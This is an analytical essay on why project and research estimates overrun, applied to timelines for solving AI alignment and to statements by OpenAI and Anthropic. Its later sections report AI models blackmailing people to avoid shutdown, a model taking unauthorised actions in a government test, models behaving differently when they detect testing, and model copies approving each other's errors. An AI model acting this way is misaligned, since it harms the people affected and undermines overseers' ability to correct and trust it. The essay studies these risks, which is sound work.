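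Among projects that cost more than twice their budget, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that extreme overruns follow a power law. The chance that such a project costs more than x times its budget is roughly

(x ÷ 2)^(−1.3)

so about 5% of them cost more than 20 times their budget. On this curve, a project that has already spent three times its budget has an even chance of finishing below about 5 times. But its average final cost is 13 times the budget, because the few worst cases are so expensive. A manager who assumes that a badly late project must be nearly finished is therefore making a mistake.

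Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen reviewed studies of time predictions in many fields and found about as much overestimation as underestimation. The average error was 20 to 30%. Software projects of at least 100 work hours had a median overrun of about 20%. Most of the earlier software studies that Flyvbjerg and colleagues list found mean cost overruns between 10% and 67%, though one company's 106 projects took, on average, twice as long as estimated.

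Software developers usually know that someone can build what the customer wants. Their record of estimates is therefore a fair guide to the engineering part of a research project, such as building an experiment, but a poor guide to how long a discovery will take. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen observe that estimation errors are large mainly when people have little experience of similar work.

### Weapons development

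RAND, which advised the US Air Force, studied work with more technical uncertainty. In *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*, Marshall and Meckling (1962) compared the earliest and latest available production cost estimates for 22 weapons and military aircraft, then adjusted for inflation and the number of units ordered. The ranges below come from their two sets of adjusted figures.

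| Type | Number | Latest ÷ earliest cost, unadjusted | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo and tanker aircraft | 4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Fighters | 9 | 2.4 | 1.7 to 1.8 |
| Bombers | 3 | 4.5 | 2.7 to 3.4 |
| Missiles | 6 | 17.1 | 4.1 to 6.4 |
| All | 22 | 6.5 | 2.4 to 3.2 |

The ratio was generally higher for types that needed larger technical advances. Marshall and Meckling thought design changes during development caused most of the error. In one of their examples, a guidance system planned at a few hundred pounds ends up weighing a ton. Estimators could then say they had priced a different weapon. Marshall and Meckling rejected this excuse because officials had used the estimates as the price of a given performance by a given date. The same reply applies to a researcher who says the original plan was sound but the problem needed a different one.

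Incentives explain part of the overrun. The government usually paid contractors whatever the work cost plus a fee, so a contractor lost little by bidding low to win the job.

This is the closest of the project samples to open-ended research, but it excludes basic research and early experiments. Marshall and Meckling left these out to keep the study manageable, and did not think they were any more predictable than the work they included. Their figures also measure the cost of making each weapon rather than the time or labour needed to develop it.

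Later weapons programmes did somewhat better. Harman (1971), in *Acquisition Cost Experience and Predictability*, found a slightly lower cost ratio in the 1960s than in the 1950s but little change overall. DefenceTalk reports that a 2006 RAND study of programmes completed over thirty years found average cost growth of 46%. This figure is probably lower partly because officials now set the baseline after much of the early design work.

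### Ninety-five predictions about AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed a sample of predictions about open-ended research. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

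Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) by journalists, writers and other amateurs. One common explanation is that a date about twenty years off makes a forecaster's work sound important but is too distant for them to be embarrassed during their career if they are wrong. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The theory failed because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

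Fifteen of the 95 predictions had already proved wrong, and these clustered similarly. Armstrong and Sotala thought that newer predictions might therefore share the same errors. This comparison is weak because 15 is a small sample, and because only predictions whose dates had passed by 2012 could have failed, which favours short-range ones. The similarity between expert and amateur predictions also doesn't prove that experts are no more accurate, because most of the predicted dates were still in the future.

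AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, later re-examined the data and found that people working on general AI expected it considerably sooner than other AI researchers did, a difference hidden by grouping them all as "experts". Dates in public statements were also about a decade earlier than those in surveys, which suggests that optimists are more likely to volunteer a date.

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", progress that comes from enough work and money, from "insight", which needs an unexpected idea. They think people can predict grind fairly well but need much wider ranges for insight. Their example of a problem that needs insight is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. They note that mathematicians rarely forecast when anyone will solve such problems.

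### What is missing from the data

Abandoned projects usually drop out of these samples. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had no final figures for cancelled computing projects, and only 29 of the 367 firms they approached agreed to take part. They think the real record is worse than the one in their data, partly because firms that track their costs carefully probably also control them better.

The curriculum expert's figures show how much it can matter whether unfinished projects are counted. Suppose 100 teams each expect to need two years. Sixty finish at times spread evenly between seven and ten years, and forty never finish. The median is 8.5 years among the finishers but 9.5 years among all 100 teams. Because only 60% of teams ever finish, no amount of extra time gives a new team an 80% chance of success.

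Competition for contracts, by contrast, produces real overruns, as with the house painters hired on low bids. In a study that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, 35 software companies bid for the same project, 17 of which had learned more about it in a preliminary study. Those 17 bid as much as 70% more on average than the others, so a client who chose the lowest bid would probably have hired a company that understood the work less well. But low bids aren't always mistakes. When Jørgensen's group hired seven companies to build the same system, the one with by far the lowest time estimate was the most competent and finished on time.

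Published cases overrepresent failures because journalists rarely write about projects that finish on schedule. Samples taken from company and government records, such as the one for computing projects, are less prone to this bias.

### Does a reference class improve forecasts?

Reference class forecasting puts the outside view into practice. Conversable Economist's *infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits* (2021) describes it as one remedy for unrealistic estimates on large projects. Buehler and colleagues tested a simple version on 123 students who had to complete a computer exercise that took about an hour.

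Students with no special instructions expected to finish an assignment in 5.5 days and took 6.8. Recalling past assignments alone made little difference. Another group recalled past assignments, worked out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, and described how that might happen. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, and 60% finished on time, compared with 29% of the group without instructions. But their average error was about the same, at 1.9 days compared with 1.8, because they now guessed too late about as often as too early.

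Marshall and Meckling reached the same conclusion about weapons. In one set of their adjusted figures, missiles cost an average of 6.4 times their first estimates. Multiplying every first estimate by 6.4 would have removed the bias, but actual costs would still have ranged from about 0.2 to 2.3 times the corrected estimates. In *Cost estimates as predictors of actual weapon costs*, Summers (1965) used 68 past estimates to develop a more careful way of adjusting new ones.

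The students who learned how long their past work had really taken became more accurate, but they were repeating a very similar task. Large projects are hard to test fairly, since a bigger budget can look accurate simply because people spend it. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe project leaders who raised their estimates when rewarded for accuracy, then worked less productively to match them.

Yudkowsky recommended the method in *Planning Fallacy*, an essay he wrote years after his own ten-year plan. He called it fairly reliable for work broadly similar to past projects, a condition researchers often can't meet.

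### Typical ratios by kind of work

| Kind of work | What the ratio measures | Typical ratio | Resemblance to open-ended research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks under two minutes | Time worked | Often below 1 | Very little |
| Student theses and everyday tasks | Days until finished | 1.6 to 1.8 | Little, because students put work off |
| Software projects over 100 hours | Labour | Median 1.2 | Some, for the engineering |
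| Computing projects | Cost | Median 1.0, mean 1.8 | Some, for the engineering |
| Large projects of all kinds | Cost | Mean 1.6 | Little, because the technology mostly exists |
| Cargo and tanker aircraft, 1950s | Cost per unit | Mean 1.2 | Little, for the same reason |
| Missiles, 1950s | Cost per unit | Mean 4.1 to 6.4 | The most, though without the basic research |

The comparison between the two weapons rows is the most useful for research, because the customer and type of contract were much the same and the projects differed mainly in how new the technology was. Most of the late projects in AI, fusion and cancer research had ratios between 2 and 9. Those ratios would be extreme for ordinary software, but the ratios for individual missiles ranged from about 1 to 15.

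## Should the record raise an estimate or only widen it?

Suppose a research team estimates that its problem will take 10 years, and its funders know that fusion planners, missile developers and builders of general AI mostly overran their estimates. The funders can raise the estimate to, for example, 20 years, or they can keep 10 as the middle value and give more probability to both 3 years and 30. Raising the estimate lowers the team's estimated chance of meeting a near deadline, while widening it increases that chance.

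### The case for raising

The argument for raising runs as follows:

1. Among past projects that resemble open-ended research, overruns far outnumber early finishes.
2. The causes of those overruns still affect people who make estimates today.
3. Today's estimators have not fully allowed for them.
4. Their middle values are therefore too low.

The evidence for overruns is good, at least for people estimating their own work on new technology. Of the famous projects, only the Human Genome Project finished well ahead of schedule, and it still took more than four-fifths of the planned time.

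One lasting cause of low estimates is the way people imagine a project. *Planning Fallacy* describes an experiment in which people gave practically the same answers whether researchers asked them for a realistic scenario or the best case they hoped for. Another cause is work that nobody has listed. Kahneman recalls that his textbook team extrapolated from its first chapters, which turned out to be easier than the rest. Divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucrats then stopped the writing for long periods.

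Research adds a further problem, because solving one subproblem often reveals others. If a team lists N subproblems and each one it solves reveals r new ones on average, the total is

N + Nr + Nr² + … = N ÷ (1 − r)

as long as r is below 1. A list of ten grows to 12.5 if r is 0.2, to 20 if r is 0.5 and to 100 if r is 0.9. A discovery can also remove items from the list, as language models made most of Lenat's handwritten rules unnecessary for general AI, but such discoveries are rare and often come from outside the team.

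Overruns can also be much larger than early finishes. This is a reason to expect a high average, but the median could still be right.

### The case for only widening

The rival argument accepts that estimates are unreliable but denies that anyone knows which way a new one is wrong:

1. The overruns people know about are a selected sample.
2. Some estimators have already corrected for overruns.
3. Many forecasts, such as those for Go and for the MATH benchmark, were too slow.
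4. A new estimate could therefore be far off in either direction, so its middle value should stay where it is.

Selection can greatly distort how often projects seem to run late. Suppose 30 of 100 projects run badly late, and historians cover half of the late ones but only a tenth of the other 70. Readers will find 15 late projects and 7 others, and conclude that 68% of projects run badly late. This is a good reason to discount famous cases, but a weaker reason to discount company and government records.

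Some forecasts put success later than it came, but most of those were made by people predicting when somebody else would succeed. They are good evidence for widening an estimate of when anyone will solve a problem. They are much weaker evidence about a team's estimate of its own work, where the case for raising the estimate is stronger.

### A ten-year estimate, adjusted three ways

A lognormal distribution is a convenient way to compare the adjustments. It describes a quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve, so taking more than twice the median time is exactly as likely as taking less than half of it. If the median is m and the standard deviation of the logarithm is s, the chance of finishing within d years is

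Φ( ln(d ÷ m) ÷ s )

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations.

If the median estimate is 10 years and s = 0.4, one standard deviation is a factor of about 1.5, so the team has roughly a two-thirds chance of finishing between 6.7 and 15 years. Widening the estimate until one standard deviation is a factor of three (s = 1.1) stretches that range to between 3.3 and 30 years. It also raises the chance of finishing within five years from 4% to 26%, because ln(5 ÷ 10) = −0.69, which is 1.73 standard deviations below the median when s = 0.4 but only 0.63 when s = 1.1.

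| Estimate | Median | Mean | Done within 5 years | Done within 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, narrow | 10 years | 11 years | 4% | 84% |
| Widened | 10 years | 18 years | 26% | 64% |
| Doubled | 20 years | 22 years | 0.03% | 24% |
| Doubled and widened | 20 years | 37 years | 10% | 40% |

Widening an estimate moves every probability towards 50%, so it increases the chance of meeting a deadline earlier than the median and reduces the chance of meeting a later one. Raising the estimate always reduces the chance of success. Doing both can still improve a team's odds, as in the five-year column, where 4% becomes 10%. With these numbers, it does so for any deadline earlier than about 6.7 years.

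Widening also raises the mean, which equals m × e^(s²/2), because the extra late outcomes are much further from ten years than the extra early ones. If a funder pays a laboratory $10 million a year until the work is done, widening raises the expected total cost from $108 million to $183 million, even though the median finishing date stays the same.

A factor of three is large, but data on mathematical conjectures give it some support. In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) studied 144 conjectures, of which mathematicians had settled 60. Their best lognormal fit has a median of 67 years and a standard deviation of a factor of 3.3. They warn that a constant 1% chance of proof each year fits about as well, and that their list probably leaves out many conjectures that were settled quickly. Someone who knows a particular problem well should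 also be able to give a narrower estimate than the spread across all problems.

The early half of the widened estimate is more doubtful than the late half, because it gives the team a 26% chance of finishing in half the time it asked for, and hardly any team in the famous cases did that. A planner could instead widen only the late side, so that the chance of finishing within five years stays at 4% but the chance of finishing within fifteen falls to 64%. For a team working alone by known methods, this seems to fit the evidence better.

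### Double counting

Adjusting an estimate for overruns makes it less accurate if the estimate already includes that adjustment. Suppose a team estimates each step of a project and the total is five years. Its manager doubles that to be safe, and a funder who has read about overruns doubles it again. If doubling once was right, the final estimate of 20 years is twice as long as it should be. The funder needs to know whether the ten-year figure is the sum of the steps or already includes a correction.

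Formal methods make it easier to tell whether an estimate already includes a correction for overruns. *From Nobel Prize to project management* examines an early use of reference class forecasting, for a tram line in Edinburgh, in which planners based the correction on records of past transport projects. Anyone reviewing such an estimate can see what the planners added and why. A margin added privately is much harder to trace, and pessimism is harder still. MIRI's leaders had already watched their own estimates grow, so multiplying their later estimates by a typical overrun ratio would partly count the same experience twice.

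A planner who both raises and widens an estimate can also count overruns twice. Suppose past projects had overrun ratios of 1, 2 and 4, equally often. The typical distance of these ratios from 1 (the root mean square of their logarithms) is a factor of about 2.4. Doubling the new estimate already corrects for the typical overrun, so the planner should then widen it by the typical distance from 2, which is a factor of about 1.8. Widening it by a factor of 2.4 would make it too wide.

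### Which reference class

Anyone who raises an estimate has to choose the past projects that supply the ratio. The best-known dispute about such choices was between the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky, who argued online in late 2008 about how fast AI might improve itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts.

Hanson took an outside view of the arrival of powerful AI. He counted perhaps four earlier jumps in growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and inferred that after the next one the economy would double in a week to a month. He also looked at Douglas Engelbart's group, which had planned to use its own tools to build better ones. The group demonstrated the computer mouse and a working hypertext system in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought that most tools need thousands of small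 insights as well as a few important ones, and plans tend to leave out the small ones.

Yudkowsky complained in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* that people could play "reference class tennis" with such arguments. One commenter had grouped the belief that powerful AI was coming with other beliefs in a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Yudkowsky could reply with a class containing the origin of life and the start of design by humans, after which little continued as before. Each class yields a different forecast, and people can choose the one that supports what they already think.

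Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for predicting when students will hand in homework, because there are many past cases and the next is no more different from them than they are from each other. He argued that a self-improving AI would differ from past cases much more than they differ from each other. Hanson answered that he had never meant to end the discussion with one projection. He thought people should ask how reliable each side's concepts have proved in use, and he trusted measurable surface features more than long chains of reasoning about hidden causes.

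In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) later compared his position to the Lucas critique in economics. Economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, but it shifted when the Federal Reserve tried to exploit it, because employers and workers changed their expectations. Yudkowsky thought trends in computing could break in the same way. If human engineers double computer speeds every 18 months, and then run on those computers, the next doublings would take 9 months, then 4.5, and speeds would become infinite after 36 months. He did not believe this literally, but he expected faster engineers to make faster progress.

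His objection is weaker against effort estimates than against Hanson's forecast. To apply an overrun ratio, a funder only needs to know how far off researchers' estimates of hard new work tend to be, not what a self-improving AI would do, and there are many examples of such errors. The Lucas critique still matters, because people did nearly all the work in those examples. The old ratios may not hold if AI systems do most of the research on a problem, which is a reason to widen the estimate.

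The choice of reference class also leaves a lot of room for judgement. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021) used past technologies to estimate the chance of general AI by 2036. Its central answer was about 8%, but other choices that Davidson found plausible gave anything from 1% to 18%. A reference class is most useful before there is evidence about how close a technology is. Davidson's method deliberately ignored such evidence, and progress since then makes even 18% look too low.

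### Time already spent

Whether a team should expect to need longer after ten years without success depends on what it knew at the start. Ord (2023) explains in *The Lindy Effect* that if the chance of success each year is constant and known, past failure makes no difference to the expected wait. If the chance is constant but unknown, failure is evidence that it is low, so the expected wait grows even though the problem has not become harder.

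The table gives the median number of further years under four assumptions. In the last column, every yearly chance of success from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the start. This assumption gives Laplace's rule, under which the chance of success in the next year is 1 ÷ (n + 2) after n years without success.

| Years already spent | Known yearly chance of 6.7% | Narrow lognormal | Widened lognormal | Laplace's rule |
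|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 3 | 11 | 11 |
| 20 | 10 | 3 | 14 | 21 |

A planner who trusts the narrow estimate will keep saying that the team is about three years from finishing, while one who widened it at the start will say 11 years and then 14. Fusion forecasters often kept predicting about the same remaining time, as the first planner does, but their predictions were longer than three years.

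Laplace's rule exaggerates the effect of failure because it begins with a 50% chance of success in the first year, which is far too high for a hard problem. Davidson prefers to start much lower, for example at 1 in 300 a year for general AI. Because that estimate already assumes the problem is hard, the 64 years of failure from 1956 to 2020 reduce the yearly chance only to 1 in 364, and the chance of success within the next 16 years from 5.1% to 4.2%.

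The situation is different when researchers are working through a fixed list of ideas. Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* describes a document that has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, each equally likely. After seven drawers turn out to be empty, the chance that the document is in the last one has risen from 10% to 33%, but the chance that it is in the desk at all has fallen from 80% to 33%. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) notes that people find this combination counterintuitive. A team down to its last approach may likewise be right to think that approach more promising than ever, even as its funders are right to lose confidence in the whole list.

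Adjusting an estimate for elapsed time can also count that time twice. Someone who knows about twenty years of failure and estimates ten more years should already have taken those twenty years into account.

### When to adjust, and how to plan

The best reason to raise an estimate is that similar people's past estimates for similar work were mostly too low. A team's own last five estimates are better evidence than the Dartmouth proposal. Other good reasons are that the figure only adds up the listed steps, or that the list of subproblems is still growing. Widening the estimate makes more sense if past errors went both ways, experts disagree about which approach could work, or the research methods may soon change. If most past projects overran but by very different amounts, as the missiles of the 1950s did, a planner should both raise and widen the estimate. An estimator who has usually been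 right about similar work doesn't need to do either.

Both adjustments are reasons to start early. To have an 80% chance of meeting a deadline, the team in the example must start 14 years ahead on its original estimate, 25 years ahead if it widens the estimate, 28 if it doubles it, and 50 if it does both. Widening alone therefore adds nearly as much time as doubling alone.

If the deadline is only five years away, doubling the estimate without widening it leaves almost no hope, and the team would do better to look for more time or an easier goal. With the widened estimate, it is worth trying at once in case the problem is easy. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* models a problem as solved once the resources spent on it reach some unknown threshold. Cotton-Barratt says in *Areas of endeavour* that the expected benefits of work on such problems often grow roughly with the logarithm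 of the resources. The widened estimate follows this pattern around its median, since going from 5 years of work to 10 adds 24 percentage points to the chance of success, and so does going from 10 to 20. Early work then brings the most benefit for the resources used. Cotton-Barratt (2015) reaches a similar conclusion about risks to human survival in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, partly because nobody knows when the risks will arrive and partly because more people will probably work on them later.

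Widening an estimate helps parallel approaches most. If four teams try independent approaches and the widened estimate gives each a 26% chance of success within five years, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.74⁴, or about 70%. That chance is 16% under the narrow estimate and 35% under the one that is both doubled and widened. Four teams cost four times as much, and the gain disappears if they all depend on the same unsolved subproblem. So if an estimate is raised because everyone has overlooked a shared subproblem, that is a reason to work on that subproblem first.

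*Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2024) models a researcher who can fund several projects, at most one of which can succeed. In the model, a search worth starting is worth continuing until it succeeds, which may never happen. Real funders have deadlines and other uses for the money, so they still need a rule for stopping.

A planner who only raises an estimate can still commit to a date, as long as it is late enough. Widening the estimate makes any date unreliable. The narrow estimate gives an 84% chance of finishing within 15 years, but the widened one reaches 84% only at 30 years, three times its median. A plan built on the widened estimate needs a fallback in case the work isn't done in time, and a way to use the result if it comes early.

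The deadline may be uncertain too. Ord (2026) argues in *Broad Timelines* that people preparing for transformative AI should plan for a wide range of arrival dates and divide their effort between work that pays off soon and work that takes years. Suppose the median estimate is 20 years for solving alignment and 10 years for the arrival of dangerous AI, and that the two times are independent and each uncertain by a factor of three. The chance that alignment comes first is then 33%, compared with 26% if dangerous AI were certain to arrive in 10 years. If the medians were swapped, uncertainty about the deadline would lower the chance from 74% to 67%.

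## Present estimates for alignment read against the record

Most alignment researchers avoid saying how many years alignment will take, but two statements from large AI companies are specific enough to check. In 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to align superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people. In 2025 Anthropic set a goal for 2027 in interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally.

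### Four years and a fifth of the computing power

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", and OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

Sutskever and Leike planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person, make sure it was trustworthy, and then use a great deal of computing power to have it solve the rest of the problem. To succeed, they would also have to convince other machine learning and safety researchers that the problem was solved. This standard is clearer than "the conquest of cancer", but it depends on the opinions of people who disagree about how hard the problem is.

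Leike explained the date in Filan's 2023 interview *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*. He wanted a goal that was ambitious but achievable, and early enough to be useful if AI advanced quickly. The team was meant to know which techniques to use by mid-2025, leaving mostly engineering, and to have mostly finished the automated researcher by mid-2026. That left one year for aligning superintelligence itself, and Leike said that nobody knew what a solution to that part would look like. Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 also gave detailed times for the early steps and left the hardest one whatever time remained.

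Leike did state in advance that the schedule depended mainly on models becoming good enough to do alignment research. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, was not good enough. If models improved slowly, the project would take longer, but the danger would also be further away.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, when Sutskever and Leike resigned. The team had about 25 other members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn 2024) reports, citing half a dozen sources, that the team never received anything close to the promised amount and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One source said that nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% each year for four years or 5% each year.

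The estimate has no overrun ratio because its funding condition was not met. Unlike in Goertzel's case, the company that set the deadline also controlled the computing power and chose to use it for other things.

OpenAI moved the remaining staff to other teams. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman said the company would rely on rigorous testing and close feedback. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described several layers of protection, including isolated test environments, alignment tests, safeguards that block misuse, and monitoring. These measures are meant to manage each new model and don't amount to a plan to solve alignment by a given date. OpenAI also had a "mission alignment" team from 2024 until early 2026, but its seven members worked to promote the company's stated mission, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

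OpenAI kept the plan for an automated researcher after the team ended. *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's current chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as giving automated alignment research priority over making models better at mathematics. But the company missed Leike's mid-2026 milestone, and the four years end in July 2027. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company was still predicting that it might be able to automate AI research fully within 18 months.

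### A brain scan by 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly on a dependable "MRI for AI", able to diagnose problems in even very advanced systems, within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. The 2027 date is a target and the later range is a forecast, so quoting only the target makes him seem more optimistic than he was.

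Anthropic had found over 30 million features, patterns of activity that match concepts people can understand, in a medium-sized model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more. If so, Anthropic had found at most about 3%. Researchers had traced only a few circuits, the chains of features that carry out a step of reasoning, and expected millions. In a more encouraging experiment, one team hid a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

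In January 2026 Leike, who had moved to Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) that the company's best overall measure was automated auditing. In this method, one AI tries to get a model to misbehave and another grades the result, so it tests the model's behaviour rather than its internal workings. Interpretability still had only a supporting role in finding problems, for example by estimating how much a model's good behaviour depended on noticing that it was in a test.

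If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, Anthropic had about thirteen months left in December 2026. The result will be hard to score because "reliably" and "most" have no numbers attached. Anthropic could fix this by having outsiders plant, say, 100 flaws in its models and stating in advance how many its researchers must find. This test would be imperfect, since planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that arise in training.

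### From six weeks to decades

Other researchers and companies have made statements that imply an estimate without giving a date. The implied estimates differ enormously, partly because they are for different goals.

Leike is near the optimistic end. He thinks alignment "increasingly looks solvable" and that the automated researcher is "in sight", though he calls the alignment of superintelligence an unsolved problem. Amodei (2026) is also hopeful, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that with the right choices people can make the risks of AI "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the operational excellence theory of alignment, the view that good engineering and moderate caution will be enough. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems but thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low for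 superintelligence.

The same essay announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve alignment and security. This implies that the company expected weeks of work to make a real difference to one model, but it is not an estimate for superintelligence. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. If so, the delay is weak evidence of how much work was needed.

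Nolan (2026) reported that earlier that year Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, and that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks. By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry should slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* takes a middle position. It uses a scale by Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, that compares the possible difficulty of alignment to inventing the steam engine, running Apollo or settling P versus NP, a famous question in theoretical computer science. Hubinger rates training away easily detected bad behaviour as no harder than the steam engine and expects Anthropic to manage it, but he thinks the full problem may be closer to Apollo. The comparison is more useful for judging the amount of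 work than the schedule. Apollo's engineers had a working theory and met their date, but a project of the same size without such a theory might overrun, as fusion research has.

Other estimates are much longer. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, says that making the risk very small would take "many years" of slower AI development. The group doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI's help. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* argues that part of the work needs one person to think deeply and combine many ideas, which has historically taken decades. MIRI's call for an international halt also implies that alignment needs more time than AI companies plan to leave, but it doesn't indicate how much.

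| Statement | Goal | Time | Testable? | Working theory? | Condition | What the author wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Align superintelligence | 4 years | Loosely | No | Computing power and capable models | To hire staff and keep building AI |
| Amodei, 2025 | Detect most problems in models | By 2027 | Loosely | In part | None stated | To keep building AI, with more interpretability |
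| Amodei, 2025 | A dependable "MRI for AI" | 5 to 10 years | Loosely | In part | Progress stays on course | The same |
| Leike, January 2026 | An automated alignment researcher | "In sight" | Loosely | In part | None stated | To continue alignment work at an AI company |
| Amodei, November 2026 | A higher standard for one model | At least 6 weeks | By Anthropic | In part | None stated | To keep building AI, more slowly |
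| Lifland, December 2026 | High confidence in aligned superintelligence | Many years | Loosely | No | Slower AI development | An international slowdown |
| *Technical philosophy* | The conceptual groundwork | Decades | No | No | None stated | A change in Anthropic's approach |

None of the statements about superintelligence rests on both a testable goal and a working theory, which the bomb, Moon and genome projects had. The authors' interests probably push the estimates apart, which can happen without anyone being dishonest. A company that expected alignment to take decades would have trouble justifying its next model, and people who campaign for a slowdown would have a weaker case if alignment needed only two years.

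Some prominent researchers give probabilities instead. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026, put the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Ryan Greenblatt thinks the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with international coordination and significant investment in safety. These figures can't be converted into years of work. Christiano's could be low because alignment is fairly easy or because dangerous AI may take longer than three years to arrive.

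### One forecast, adjusted

Amodei's estimate of 5 to 10 years is the best of these statements to adjust because it is a forecast with a range. If he meant a median of 7 years from April 2025 and an 85% chance of success within 10 years, a lognormal curve fits, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of about 1.4.

There are good reasons to raise the median. Amodei was forecasting work by his own company and field, he relied on a run of recent successes, and nothing in his essay suggests that he allowed for the usual overruns. In the earlier cases, projects without a working theory took at least 2.6 times as long as planned. But people did nearly all that research by hand, and interpretability researchers do have a partial theory, so doubling the median is a reasonable compromise. The ratios of actual to planned time also varied widely in the past, which justifies increasing the standard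 deviation to a factor of 2.

| Version | Median date | By end of 2027 | By April 2030 | By April 2035 | By April 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 2032 | 0.3% | 17% | 85% | 99.9% |
| Widened | 2032 | 8% | 31% | 70% | 94% |
| Doubled and widened | 2039 | 0.9% | 7% | 31% | 70% |

Together, the two adjustments lower a high probability of success by 2035 to less than one in three. The middle row is for readers who expect AI assistance to cancel out the usual overrun.

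The tiny figure for 2027 in the first row depends on the shape of the curve, but it suggests Anthropic's target was either less demanding than a full "MRI" or much more ambitious than Amodei's own forecast. He wrote in 2025 that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If it does, even his unadjusted forecast has interpretability arriving several years too late, so his argument for gaining time doesn't depend on the adjustment.

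### Why alignment may overrun by more than most projects

Alignment gets harder as AI improves, whereas the temperature needed for fusion does not rise as reactors improve. Leike calls current work alignment "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what models produce. Researchers rely on this ability to make training data and judge progress, and many of their methods won't work the same way once they can't follow what a model is doing.

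A project can take much longer if new work keeps being added to it. If four years of alignment work remain and each year of AI progress adds another six months, the remaining work shrinks by only six months a year, so finishing takes eight years. If each year adds nine months of work, finishing takes sixteen years, and if it adds a full year, researchers never finish. AI progress may also speed up. Christiano thinks that in the six months after AI research becomes fully automatic, algorithms could improve more than they have in the nine years since the transformer. Alignment researchers would then have to keep up with about eighteen times the recent pace of progress.

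Success is also hard to recognise. In 2023 Leike worried more about models that were "probably fine" than about models that everyone knew were unsafe. He imagined a company that loses a billion dollars for every week it delays a release, while its alignment experts keep reporting that their tests are inconclusive. A team might declare alignment solved too early, or keep testing for years after it has succeeded, whereas an engineer can see that a rocket has failed to reach the Moon.

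Events in 2026 show how incomplete the tests are. Leike reported in January that agentic misalignment, which includes models blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, had fallen to essentially zero in Anthropic's models since September 2025. In late July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Mythos 5 model had taken unauthorised actions during a British government cybersecurity test. The findings are compatible because they concern different situations, but a good score on known problems was a poor guide to behaviour in a new one.

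Automating the research could make errors harder to catch. A commenter on Leike's essay pointed out that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. Copies of one model, or several closely related models, may all make the same subtle mistake and then approve each other's work. Waymo's fleet also had shared faults, but a stopped car is easy to notice. Leike conceded that his team worked for much of 2025 on hard tasks whose results are difficult to judge, and made little progress.

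### Why it may overrun by less

Alignment researchers can use partial results immediately, unlike fusion researchers. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 and the much better aligned Sonnet 4.5 in September. Leike attributes such improvements largely to simple changes in training. Removing one set of training data for another model, Opus 4.5, made it less likely to detect that it was being tested and improved its behavior.

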